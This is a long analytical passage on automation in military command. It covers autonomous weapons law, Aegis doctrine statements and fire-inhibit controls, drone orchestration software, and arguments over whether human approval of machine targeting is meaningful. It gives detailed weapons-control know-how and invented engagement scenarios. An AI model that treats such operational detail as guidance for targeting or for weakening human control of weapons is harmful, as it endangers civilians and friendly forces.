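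American law shows how a formal requirement for human control can survive this change. Since 1987, the law has allowed ballistic missile defences to use lethal fire only by "affirmative human decision", a phrase that Bode and Watts say nobody has defined. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, observed that little more than "a warm body" at the control station would satisfy the requirement.

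The study has limits as evidence. Bode and Watts worked from public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and often couldn't find out what rules governed the use of automatic modes. Their detailed cases are all failures, so they can show how thin control goes wrong but not how often. They also infer the norm from what states build and leave unsaid. Air defence crews mostly lack time because something is flying towards them, whereas the staff on the coast lacks time because it has too many proposals. Their point about gradual change through upgrades applies best to the coastal staff, since software for assigning boats will also arrive in successive versions.

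### When the software is the weapon

Under the Pentagon's rules, a weapon system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human action. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Bondar and Mande (2026) point out that this test concerns what a system does. Officials nevertheless tend to apply it to the object that delivers the force, such as a drone. Bondar and Mande conclude that orchestration software can already select and engage targets, as the rules use those terms, because it can determine when and what to strike. They also conclude that it will soon do so without a human operator in the loop. They would count the software itself as an autonomous weapon system whenever it meets the test.

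Bondar and Mande want the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, and they think human operators can't process the volume of data that uncrewed warfare will produce. Writing after a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days, they hoped the update would hold the software that directs the drones to the same standards of assurance and accountability as the munitions. Their diagnosis nevertheless supports the critics, because they argue that the decision to strike lies in that software.

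Bondar and Mande's leading example is Delta, the Ukrainian software that gives units a shared picture of the battlefield and keeps drones out of one another's way. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and Bondar and Mande think the force would be ungovernable without Delta. The example shows how much a force can come to depend on orchestration software, but it doesn't show software choosing targets alone. They describe a typical strike by a single small drone as the work of three to six people, including a commander who decides on the attack.

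As long as a commander approves each target, the software does not meet the legal test for an autonomous weapon, because the approval counts as further human intervention. If the commander has 30 seconds and no practical way to refuse, the software in effect selects the target, but the rules still treat it as an aid to a human decision. The ICRC's 2026 paper on autonomous weapons would not cover this case either, because the paper excludes decision-support software. In a separate submission to the UN, the ICRC accepts that such software may reduce civilian harm if people design and use it well, but insists that the legal duties stay with its users.

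Article 36 has extended its campaign to cover the gap. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for recommending targets until international rules exist. Bondar and Mande are worried about much the same software, but they want the Pentagon to build it faster.

### Control through aims and limits

The best reply to the critics is that approving each shot was never a good measure of control. One commander might spend 30 seconds on each proposed attack through the night. Another might spend the afternoon deciding that their boats may fire only at missile launchers, only before dawn and never within two kilometres of a nearby village. The second commander approves no individual shots but may get results closer to what they wanted.

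Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can and should combine highly autonomous systems with human control. On their account, control depends on whether the system responds to the right human reasons, so a person can be present at every step and still not have control. They also note that legal scholars and ethicists disagree about what preserves control. Some think careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures can do so, while others insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

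According to this reply, a 30-second approval may be worthless, but human control remains because the commander can exercise it earlier, with more time and more alternatives. The other conditions still apply. The commander has to understand how the software will interpret the limits, and somebody has to be able to call off the boats if the villagers move.

Article 36 notes that the laws of war require human judgement about each "attack", which may include several shots at several objects. If one authorisation covers a whole coast for a whole night, it stretches the meaning of "attack", and an operation that looks lawful overall could contain strikes that would be unlawful on their own. Article 36 also argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer period always reduce control, because the commander can predict less of what the system will meet.

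The ICRC's legal standard is stricter still. It requires users of an autonomous weapon to assess beforehand the lawfulness of every strike it might make, throughout the area and period of its use, and to allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under tight constraints. A missile launcher is a military target by its nature, but a barn becomes one only when a crew hides a launcher inside, and a target description written beforehand can't easily specify which barn that will be. Limits set in advance could therefore give a commander firm control over boats that may attack only warships on an otherwise empty sea, but much weaker control over boats that may attack any building where a launcher might be hidden.

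## The case for delegating to machines within limits set in advance

If an officer has too little time to decide during a fight, the commander can set limits beforehand, and engineers can build the machine so that it can't fire outside them. Writing for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues in *A Human-Centric Framework* that American policy dwells on what an operator can do after switching a weapon on and neglects what has to happen first. Deveraux would treat autonomous weapons much like other destructive munitions, so a trained and certified staff that has planned a lawful attack has exercised the necessary judgement, even if nobody supervises the weapon afterwards. The Cipher Brief similarly argues that when an operator can't check a machine's choices, more of the responsibility falls on the developers, the testers and the commanders who decided what the machine could do.

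Deveraux also wants to define the "loop" so broadly that it includes designing the weapon and giving it a mission. This settles the dispute by definition, because no weapon could ever be outside human control. A commander who let the boats attack anything on the coast would be as much in control as one who limited them to missile launchers. The case for delegation is stronger when it rests on particular limits, which armed forces have the most practice writing for air defence.

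### How an Aegis captain decides in advance

Aegis, a combat system that connects a warship's radar to its weapons, was first fielded by the US Navy in 1983. In *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper, Montgomery (2019) describes how the crew instructs its central computer with "doctrine statements". These are if-then rules about tracks, the objects the radar is following. A statement can test a track's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed, how close it will pass to the ship, and whether it answers an identification signal as a friendly aircraft would. If the track meets every condition, the computer may take the action the statement permits.

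Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) sets out four modes for using weapons:

| Mode | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Works out how to hit it and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Does part of the calculation | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Does more of the work | Takes a positive action before the ship can fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the conditions | Can intervene, but need not approve |

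A crew can combine the modes. It might require a sailor's approval against aircraft but use Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning.

Officers and senior sailors start writing the statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew disables its weapons and runs the statements to see whether anything in the area would trigger one. The crew also prepares a package for a saturation attack, in which more missiles arrive than people could handle one by one. The captain can activate the package with one button.

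Only the captain has that power. The captain can delegate it to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf, but only in writing. The ship also has a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch. Unless the key is in and turned to green, no voltage reaches the launchers, whatever command the software sends.

Scharre watched a crew demonstrate the modes in a simulator. A manual launch took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missile launched a few seconds after the officer turned the key, and the officer then immediately turned the key back. The crew also showed it could destroy a missile in flight.

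The crew had tight control, but they were dealing with one target at a time. In a saturation attack the key would have to stay on, because turning it off would disable the ship's whole defence. So the veto is hardest to use in the situation the Navy built Auto-Special for. Deveraux shares the critics' doubts about live supervision of such fast systems, but thinks the decisions people make beforehand matter more.

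Aegis's good safety record is stronger evidence of the Navy's caution than of how well the automation works. Scharre reported in 2018 that nothing comparable had happened in the nearly thirty years since an Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner. But Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active. Montgomery likewise found that a human normally decided whether to fire. Crews can't have learned much about how Auto-Special behaves over long periods if they seldom switch it on.

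Phalanx guards only the area around one ship or base, so its short range is itself a limit. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) explains that air defences usually recognise threats by trajectory and speed, and that Phalanx checks, among other things, whether an object is getting closer. Patriot, a ground-based system, protects a larger area. When Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, they could choose among only a handful of modes, and designers had written the rules years before. Scharre therefore sees Aegis automation as expressing the captain's intent and Patriot automation as expressing its designers' intent, which the crew might not fully understand. Galluch had served for 18 years before commanding an Aegis ship, while the officer who made the decision in the first of those Patriot shootdowns was a 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training.

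### Limits a commander can set

Deveraux would give staffs a checklist for planning each mission. Together with Aegis practice and the conclusions of a UN expert group in 2023, it suggests six kinds of limit:

- Target type: the machine may attack only incoming missiles, for example, or only tracked vehicles.
- Area: it may search and fire only inside a stated zone, and may have to follow a set flight path to get there.
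- Duration: the authority expires at a stated time, or after a certain period without human contact.
- Number of engagements: the machine must stop after a given number of attacks or shots.
- Required identification: it needs particular evidence before it fires, such as a missing friendly signal or at least three vehicles moving as a convoy.
- Return of authority: under stated conditions it must stop and wait for a person. As Deveraux describes current US rules, a weapon that can't finish its mission within its limits must get new instructions, and if it can't, it must return to base or destroy itself.

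*Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in The American Mind, proposes setting such limits through weapons control statuses, the orders that already govern how freely air defence crews may fire. Commanders could choose the loosest status only where targets are easy to tell apart.

A cap on the number of shots matters because the other limits depend on the machine recognising things correctly. For Scharre, the main question about an autonomous weapon is how much damage it could do before a person next has a chance to intervene. For a single fault, a rough ceiling is

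wrong shots ≤ the smallest of: shots carried, shots authorised, firing rate × time until somebody can stop it

If a ship fires a missile every five seconds and an officer needs 20 seconds to notice a mistake and turn the key to stop the firing, the mistake could waste four missiles. If a group of drones is out of contact for six hours, the time limit hardly helps, and a mistake could waste as many weapons as the drones carry or the cap allows, whichever is lower.

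### One night's written delegation

Suppose that one of the crewed vessels in the launcher hunt is an Aegis destroyer, and that intelligence warns of a large missile attack from the coast. The captain signs this order, in which all the figures are invented:

1. The tactical action officer on watch may activate Auto-Special between 22:00 and 06:00, but only if the radar shows at least four incoming missiles.
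2. If an air track is within 25 kilometres, on a bearing between 030 and 120 degrees, below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres a second, and if it will pass within a kilometre of the ship and gives no friendly signal, then engage it.
3. Fire no more than two interceptors at any track, and no more than sixteen in total.
4. Turn the key off after ten minutes, or sooner if the ship's identification equipment fails or a friendly aircraft reports entering the sector. Only the captain may renew the authority.

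At 02:10, eight missiles appear 25 kilometres away, flying at 280 metres a second, and will arrive in about 89 seconds. If a manual launch takes 40 seconds and the crew handles one track at a time, it can fire at two of them. Semi-Auto allows four if each track takes 20 seconds, and Auto-Special allows all eight within 40 seconds if each takes five. These figures ignore the interceptors' own flight time, and a real crew could do some of the work in parallel. An airliner overhead is too high to meet the captain's conditions for automatic fire and the ship's helicopter is too slow, so no officer has to spend time on them.

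Suppose a ninth track appears among the missiles. It is one of the force's own jets, damaged and flying low to stay off enemy radar, and its radio and identification equipment have failed. The pilot is heading for the destroyer to eject near a friendly ship. The jet is low, fast, inbound and silent, and it comes from the direction of the coast, so it meets every condition. The captain had allowed for airliners and helicopters but not for a friendly jet flying like a missile.

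The conditions for returning authority aren't met, because the ship's own equipment still works and the pilot can't report anything. The tactical action officer could turn the key, but that would expose the ship to eight real missiles. The software follows the order exactly and fires at the jet.

The captain could exempt the route that returning aircraft normally take, but an enemy who learned of this could send missiles along it. Testing the rules on arrival doesn't reveal the problem, because no damaged jet flies past during the test. The warning time is also uncertain, because temperature, humidity, wind and the state of the sea strongly affect how radar energy travels, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security forum. If the radar first detects the missiles at 12 kilometres, the crew has 43 seconds of warning.

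Even a well-made rule, written beforehand, can lead to the death of a friendly pilot. Its supporters have to argue that this risk is smaller than the risk of losing the ship and everyone aboard, which is a strong argument in a saturation attack.

### Why defence suits this method better than search

A destroyer's captain can describe an incoming missile by its height, speed and direction, and very few other objects fit that description. The danger lasts minutes, and the crew is next to the equipment. The captain's goal of keeping the ship safe also stays the same from one hour to the next.

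Armed forces have set tighter limits in more difficult surroundings. SIPRI reports that Phalanx can defend a ship against both missiles and fast attack boats, while Centurion, a related land-based gun, can engage only incoming projectiles. It attributes the difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target or causing collateral damage.

Ukraine uses the same approach with cheap drones. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, its Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming Russian drones under rules set in advance, without a person approving each interception. People still validate the targets found by Ukraine's Avengers software, which can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for possible attack. *Human vs. Machine* argues that requiring approval for every interception during a mass drone attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The example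 shows which decisions a country at war has delegated, but the article gives no results for Octopus, so it is unclear how reliably the interceptor tells Russian drones from Ukrainian ones.

A dispersed force searching for a launcher has a much harder task than the destroyer. Suppose the software in both cases mistakes one harmless object in 10,000 for a permitted target. The destroyer might assess 30 harmless tracks in its ten minutes of automatic fire, so the expected number of mistakes is 0.003. If twelve drones each assess 200 civilian vehicles an hour for six hours, they assess 14,400 in total, and the expected number of mistakes is about 1.4, or 480 times as many. In practice the software would probably be less accurate on land, because a farm truck carrying irrigation pipe resembles a launcher more closely than an airliner resembles a missile.

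The Pentagon faced this problem with the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small weapon that would fly over an area and find vehicles by itself. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Deveraux quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as saying that leaders feared attacks on the wrong targets, especially as the search area or the mission's duration grew. Deveraux also blames cost for the failure of such weapons to spread, since commanders didn't want to waste an expensive munition on an area that might be empty. Cheap drones remove the worry about waste. Better recognition software could reduce the number of mistakes, but if a force checks ten times as many vehicles, the error rate has to fall to a tenth of what it was just to keep the number of mistakes the same.

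The aims of an attack can also change while it is under way. Political leaders might agree to a ceasefire, or the commander might decide to follow the truck to its depot instead of destroying it. Drones that have lost contact will carry on with the old plan until their authority expires.

Some offensive tasks are closer to missile defence. Deveraux's most persuasive example is the hunt for air defence radars, which emit distinctive signals and may be deep in enemy territory. But Deveraux would also let drones look for command posts by searching for tents with heavy radio emissions, and a field hospital with satellite equipment might fit that description. A policy that allowed attacks only on easily recognised military targets would avoid this risk. Deveraux considers that option but thinks it would make the weapons less useful, and prefers to prohibit certain actions and leave the rest to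 commanders. Much would then depend on how narrowly each commander described the target. There is little combat experience to go on. Bondar and Mande report in a paper for CSIS that nobody has fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone, though Russia's V2U comes closest.

### Limits that loosen or collide

Commanders may loosen the limits when a battle is going badly. In one of Deveraux's scenarios, drones protect a ground unit from the air while an operator supervises them. The commander could end the supervision if the unit came under attack or was in danger of being overrun, so that the operator could fight. Deveraux also accepts less certainty about targets when the enemy is overwhelming a position. But whoever judges whether the situation is that desperate may be about to die, and so has a strong reason to choose the looser rule.

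Pressure also comes from above. Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary of defence can waive most of the Pentagon's review of new autonomous weapons "in cases of urgent military need". Montgomery imagines an American destroyer near a Chinese-held reef with its key turned off when supersonic missiles arrive. The crew has less than five seconds, and the ship is lost. If that happened, other captains would probably keep their keys on for longer.

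The best reply is that commanders can also plan in advance how to loosen the limits. A saturation package is a looser set of rules that the captain approves in calm conditions and the crew tests. If the captain delegates the power to activate it, a written order records who held that power. Deveraux wants units to report and investigate every unintended attack, with a shared database like the military's aviation safety database. Some limits can also be physical, such as the Aegis key. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force has fielded a system, which is a reason to demand such features before buying it.

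These measures should work fairly well on a ship, where the crew sees what it has hit and investigators can examine the records. They are weaker for drones far behind enemy lines. Deveraux expects that many of the drones' strikes would go unobserved, in which case nobody may find out that a limit was too loose.

Another objection is that systems can each stay within their limits and still fail together. Suppose a second destroyer sails close to the first under an identical order, so that every incoming missile meets the conditions on both ships. The enemy sends two waves of eight missiles. Each ship fires two interceptors at every missile in the first wave and reaches its cap of sixteen. Together they have fired 32 interceptors at eight missiles, and neither ship can fire automatically at the second wave.

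Rules can also interact unexpectedly on a single ship. The Aegis operators Montgomery interviewed didn't fully trust the system, partly because they didn't understand how its doctrine statements interacted. Galluch told Scharre that crews test how the statements overlap. Both accounts can be true because a crew can test only the situations it thinks of. Scharre adds that a flaw in one machine is likely to exist in every machine of the same type. Ten boats with the same faulty rule would all make the same mistake, whereas ten officers facing the same confusing picture would probably make different decisions.

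Commanders can reduce these risks by giving each ship its own sector, by linking the ships so that they share one count of interceptors, or by rehearsing together. These measures are practical for two destroyers from the same navy but much harder for thirty units that form new combinations every night, because nobody can rehearse every combination. Confining each boat to its own sector would prevent most of the collisions but also stop the boats from recombining, which is the main advantage Clark and colleagues claim for a dispersed force.

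## The case that the pressure to automate command is overstated

Advocates of machine control and most of their critics agree that coordination overload will push decisions towards software. Sceptics doubt that this is inevitable or will happen soon. Some of their reasons concern war, politics and responsibility, and would still apply even if software improved. Others are based on what AI could do in 2022 or 2023, and several of these no longer hold.

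### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) treats AI as an economic input that has become cheap. Avi Goldfarb is a professor at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer, studies international relations at Georgia Tech. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as recognising a truck in a blurred picture or forecasting where it will go. Judgement means deciding how much each outcome matters. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect cheap prediction to make good data and clear judgement more valuable, just as cheaper bread makes people want more butter.

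The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a short account of the study, gives the example of an umbrella. AI may be able to forecast rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying one. The launcher hunt has the same structure. Let B be the value of destroying a real launcher, C the harm of hitting a harmless truck, and p the software's estimate of the probability that this truck is a launcher. Attacking is worthwhile if

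p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (B + C)

A commander who considers a wrong strike four times as bad as a missed launcher will attack when the probability that the target is a launcher is above 0.8. One who considers it nine times as bad will wait for 0.9. If the software estimates 0.85, the first will attack and the second will wait, and better image recognition can't determine which ratio is right.

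This shows that human judgement matters, but the number of officers who can exercise it stays the same. If software finds ten times as many possible launchers, someone has to make ten times as many of these judgements. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument therefore partly supports the case for overload, because the human judgement they emphasise is what will run short.

The commander could also choose the ratio once and let the software apply it to every truck, much as an Aegis captain writes doctrine statements. Lindsay accepts that full automation may be feasible when people can specify a decision completely in advance and have plenty of data for recognising the situation. So people have to supply the values, but not for each truck unless the right ratio keeps changing, as it might well do if a truck parks beside a clinic or ceasefire talks begin.

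Part of the argument is out of date. In 2023 Lindsay called judgement "a consummately human task" and wrote that AI could not make value judgements, but a current language model will readily produce an acceptable ratio of villagers killed to launchers destroyed, along with arguments for it. The model still has no commission, no court can punish it, and it has no authority to set that ratio. Those objections are about responsibility, and they would apply equally to a model whose ratios were better than the commander's. They are reasons why an armed force should keep the judgement with people, but they are not evidence that it will.

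### What war does to automation

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) argues that AI has done well in business because institutions there supply consistent data and agreed goals. Lindsay's examples include ride-hailing, to which Clark and colleagues compare their software for assigning units. A ride-hailing company has standard maps and records of many past trips. Its passengers want the driver to find them, whereas the launcher's crew tries to avoid the drones.

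Lindsay examines whether war meets eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable to machine learning. The third column below separates doubts about AI's abilities from doubts that would remain even if AI improved.

| Automation is easier when | Lindsay's doubt about war | What the doubt rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs are well defined | Hundreds of factors interact | The nature of war |
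| Many past examples exist | Each war has unique features | The nature of war, and how many examples AI needs |
| Goals and feedback are clear | Aims are ambiguous, disputed and changeable | Politics |
| The task needs no long reasoning or common sense | Most command decisions need both | AI's abilities in 2023 |
| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | Superiors and courts martial ask for reasons | Responsibility |
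| Errors are tolerable | Tolerance is low in a hostage rescue or nuclear operation | The purpose of the task |
| The task changes slowly | Both sides keep adapting | The enemy |
| The task needs no physical skill | Even staff officers travel, inspect and fix things | The abilities of robots |

The doubt about whether AI can reason has weakened most. Lindsay wrote that all the AI then attracting attention was automated prediction and that artificial general intelligence was "still just science fiction". Current AI agents can work through long tasks and draw on wide background knowledge. They can write out reasons for a plan, although a fluent explanation may not describe how the model arrived at it. General-purpose models need fewer examples of a particular task than older, specialised ones, which eases the shortage of data. Enemy adaptation and disagreements over aims remain problems.

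Lindsay argues that the more an organisation has standardised a task, the easier it should be to automate, so the best prospects for military AI are in logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. Doctrine can make more tasks suitable for automation by breaking complicated operations into simple steps and templates. A navy could use templates to make it easier to automate matching drones with boats. But an enemy could learn the templates, and Clark and colleagues want software largely to make the force hard to predict.

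Writing for Georgia Tech (2026), Lindsay compares this theory with recent operations in Iran and Venezuela, where the US military used Anthropic's Claude with Palantir's Maven system to find and prioritise targets. Lindsay attributes the systems' success to decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled people, and maintains that digital systems are only as good as the organisations using them. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since any success can count as a sign of good institutions.

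A 1985 warning by the computer scientist David Parnas has held up better. Parnas resigned from a panel advising on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. Its planners justified automation by the speed of the incoming missiles, but Parnas objected that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before its first use. He argued that military software became reliable because people repaired it in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes could be found on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

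Ukraine has had time to adapt. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the country cut its testing and approval of new uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Parnas's objection therefore applies best to the first hours of a war, when orchestration software would face a determined enemy for the first time.

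Automation also creates coordination work. In the launcher hunt, somebody has to get permission to use an ally's pictures, make one boat's software work with another's, and check whether the enemy has corrupted the data. Lindsay describes real military software as "a tangled mess of many loops" and expects armed forces that use more AI to depend more on people. Steckler's evidence supports this. Ukrainian engineers spend hours getting AI software to run on different makes of drone as the software changes, and in 2024 the manager of a US Army AI project described the data as scattered and unlabelled.

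This is a strong objection to the claim that software will reduce total work. It is a weaker objection to the claim that software relieves overload, because overload concerns the people in charge during a fight. If fifty technicians work all week so that one officer has ten fewer decisions to make at 02:10, the officer's load falls even though total work rises. That benefit disappears if the software fails at 02:10 and the officer has to sort it out. AI that writes and repairs code may also take over some of the technicians' work.

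### How armed forces have used AI

Anthony King, of the University of Exeter, is wary of forecasts about autonomous weapons and prefers to study what armed forces have already done. *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) finds that they have used AI mainly to process data, especially to find targets. In 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI-processed data to help Ukraine identify Russian positions, many of which were then hit by artillery or rockets. King also examines how the British Army used data to direct mass COVID testing in Liverpool in 2020. By contrast, when the US Army flew 97 drones against a designated target in a trial at Fort Irwin, people had programmed the swarm beforehand.

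King (2024) argues in *Robot Wars* that other scholars overestimate what autonomous swarms can do, underestimate how much they depend on other weapons, and wrongly presume that they favour the attacker. If swarms need artillery and crewed aircraft to be effective, an army that automates its swarms must still coordinate with human staffs. If swarms don't favour the attacker, a side has less reason to fear that waiting will make it lose.

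*AI, Automation, and War* (King, 2025) extends the case with 123 interviews in the United States, Britain and Israel, and concludes that AI won't replace human commanders. Interviews are a good way to learn how an office uses a program, but they are less reliable for learning who makes the decisions, because official policy requires human judgement and few officers would volunteer that they had stopped exercising it.

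King's doubts about swarms have held up so far. Steckler reports that the head of The Fourth Law, a company that makes autonomous drone technology, called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026. Ukrainian systems marketed as capable of swarming still have at least one pilot in control. But the overload argument doesn't depend on swarms. Even if the thirty units in the launcher hunt were simple machines that never communicated with one another, a program at headquarters could still choose which of them attacks.

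### Speed and orientation

Johnson thinks Boyd cared most about the orientation part of his decision cycle, the understanding that people build from experience, culture and new information. In Johnson's view, soldiers miss this when they take the cycle as advice to go through it faster than the enemy, as they often do. In Boyd's fuller version of the cycle, orientation shapes what people notice, decide and do, and the results then change their orientation. Boyd also expected the cycle to take longer at higher levels of command. The quick rhythm of small units has to fit within the slower rhythm of headquarters, or the force loses its cohesion.

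Deciding faster doesn't help a staff that has mistaken decoys for real targets. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys, according to Steckler. Suppose the enemy parks ten inflatable launchers along the coast. One staff hits all ten within ten minutes, using up ten missiles and revealing where its boats are. Another takes half an hour, notices that none of the launchers has left tyre tracks, and saves its missiles.

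The American campaign in Iran raises the same question on a larger scale. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, and Steckler concludes that faster targeting did not bring strategic success. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already criticised an approach to war that puts efficiency above all else and assumes everything is calculable. The campaign is a good reason not to judge success by the number of strikes, but it can't show that the speed was worthless, because nobody knows how a slower campaign would have gone.

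Clark and colleagues share much of Johnson's reading of Boyd, since they also want to disrupt the enemy's orientation, but they disagree with Johnson about whether software can improve a commander's orientation. Johnson argues that algorithms trained on fixed data cope badly with new situations, whereas people can reason from scraps of evidence to the best explanation. That contrast is now much weaker, because a current model can propose several explanations for a puzzling situation and revise them as reports arrive. It might detect the missing tyre tracks before a tired officer does. Johnson's questions about when to seek peace, or when restraint will work better than force, don't depend on the model's abilities in the same way, because people disagree about the aims themselves.

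Johnson's argument about orientation applies to campaigns and planning, where a staff can use an extra half hour. It does not apply to the destroyer captain facing eight approaching missiles, who has 89 seconds and did most of the orienting weeks earlier.

### Ways to cut the load without machines

A commander with too much to coordinate can change the organisation, and splitting the job into smaller tasks has the largest immediate effect. If the thirty units form two groups, each with six camera drones, three relays, five armed boats and one crewed vessel, each commander has 90 possible chains (6 × 3 × 1 × 5), for a total of 180 compared with 1,440 for the undivided force. The commanders lose the 1,260 chains that cross between the groups, and one of those might include the only boat within range.

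Simpler plans work in much the same way. A standing instruction that the nearest free boat always fires would save the staff from comparing ten boats. But the nearest boat would sometimes be one with a failing engine, and the enemy might work out the rule.

Extra staff have to keep one another informed. Giving each of the coast's 240 hourly proposals a five-minute check would take 40 officers instead of four, with each reviewing for half the hour. Suppose that each officer beyond the first four adds half a minute of messages an hour for every officer, including the newcomer. With 40 officers, each then has only 12 minutes left for reviews, and together they manage 96 checks. Adding more officers would lower that total. Ten separate teams of four avoid the extra messages and manage all 240 checks, but two teams may send boats after the same truck. The half-minute figure is invented, but the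 example illustrates why armies divide large staffs into teams instead of only enlarging them.

Ukraine is good evidence that a country at war can supply people to fly its drones on a large scale. According to Steckler, it deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day and trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, even though it has more autonomous technology available than before. A pilot of a small attack drone needs about three months of practice to become minimally effective. Adding pilots does not, however, make thousands of drones act together as one force, which is a separate task.

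Delegation to human subordinates, which armies call mission command, has the longest tradition. The commander states the aim, and junior leaders choose how to achieve it. Johnson points out that trust and a shared outlook let these leaders respond to local events without waiting for headquarters, which may speed up the whole cycle. Mission command also suits a force that expects jamming. The coast commander could tell one lieutenant to stop launches from the northern valley and another to watch the road, and let each decide how to do it.

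But the overload may simply shift to the lieutenants. Johnson doubts that training and recruitment will prepare junior officers to run the whole decision cycle while also judging whether an AI system's output is reliable. Better information can also tempt generals to interfere in small decisions, so junior officers get less practice and may struggle when communications fail. General Mark Milley, when he was the US Army's chief of staff, called the Army "overly centralized, overly bureaucratic, and overly risk averse".

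Johnson also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complicated systems. Perrow argued that complex systems need people on the spot to make decisions, while processes in which one fault quickly causes another need central control. A force with both problems can't fully meet either need. Thirty units that share six relays could easily be in that position, since a lieutenant who borrows a relay for the northern valley may cut off the boat watching the road.

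### Why adoption is slow

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight barriers to military AI, including weak components, cautious officers, procurement rules and the time people take to approve attacks. The Pentagon's Replicator programme was supposed to deliver several thousand expendable autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds. Pentagon officials told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause. During fighting with Houthi forces in 2024, a US Navy captain postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat.

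The Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones failed despite years of support. In Iraq in 2006, an earlier pairing of Apaches and drones had raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent, according to the brigade's commander. But the Shadow was slower to launch than the Apache and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apache could. Its controls were poorly integrated with the cockpit, which gave busy crews more to manage. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army kept the programme going until 2025, partly because its culture rewarded persistence and gave junior leaders few ways to report problems.

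The crews solved their coordination overload by using fewer machines, an option that advocates of automation tend to overlook. They could do this because they had better sources of reconnaissance. A navy that had replaced its destroyers with thirty small units would have no such alternative.

Slow adoption gives armed forces time, but it doesn't show how much of command they will eventually automate. In a total war against an equal opponent, Steckler expects political objections to fall away first, bureaucracy to speed up and military culture to give way under pressure. Shortages of batteries, rare earths and basic chips would last longer, as would the work of fitting new systems into units. Steckler also expects commanders to keep their authority to approve force for the immediate future.

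Most of those lasting shortages affect drones. Copying headquarters software requires no rare earths, and Steckler accepts that such software is simpler to build and scale. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. So the evidence of delay is strong for autonomous drones but weak for the targeting software that might take over a commander's choices.

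### When decision support decides

Lindsay said in a radio interview that "decision support systems are where the real action is" (Georgia Tech, *Jon Lindsay on NPR's Short Wave Podcast*, 2026). Critics of automation can agree, because they think authority moves through these systems. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* likewise argues that the software may have shaped the decision before anybody authorises a strike. Johnson cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who regards undisclosed filtering as a form of power over people. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), a review of King's book, argues that corporate software automates combat judgement and leaves just enough procedural human control to deflect responsibility.

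The figures from Iran fit either view. The force averaged about 340 strikes a day, roughly a fifteenth of the 5,000 targets that Maven could reportedly process, so if the two figures are comparable, it did not strike most of its potential targets. Commanders may have chosen among the candidates by comparing them with their aims, in which case the software informed their decisions, as King would say. Or they may have started at the top of a ranked list and stopped when they ran out of aircraft, in which case the ranking largely determined which targets they struck.

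Sceptics can answer that commanders have always depended on other people's filtering. A general in 1944 saw only the intelligence that officers chose to pass on. But the general could question those officers, and different officers would have left out different things. One program used by every headquarters may leave out the same thing everywhere. Whether the program supports decisions or makes them therefore depends on whether officers consult other sources and sometimes reject its recommendations, which can't be judged from their job descriptions.

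### Six disputed questions

The four positions make different predictions about six matters:

1. How fast does the number of combinations grow, and how many must a commander really weigh? The case for machine control needs the useful options to outgrow a human staff. Sceptics expect groups and simple rules to remove most of them.
2. How many machines can one person supervise? If supervision experiments support a high number even in difficult conditions, a modest increase in staff might be enough.
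3. Why did the crews of the USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries shoot down the wrong aircraft? Critics blame control that had become too thin, while supporters of advance limits can point to rules and training that somebody could have improved.
4. Do people who approve machine proposals really check them? King's distinction between informing commanders and replacing them depends on the answer.
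5. What happens in wargames, field trials and new programmes? Advocates predict a large advantage for machine control, and sceptics expect delegation to human subordinates to close much of the gap.
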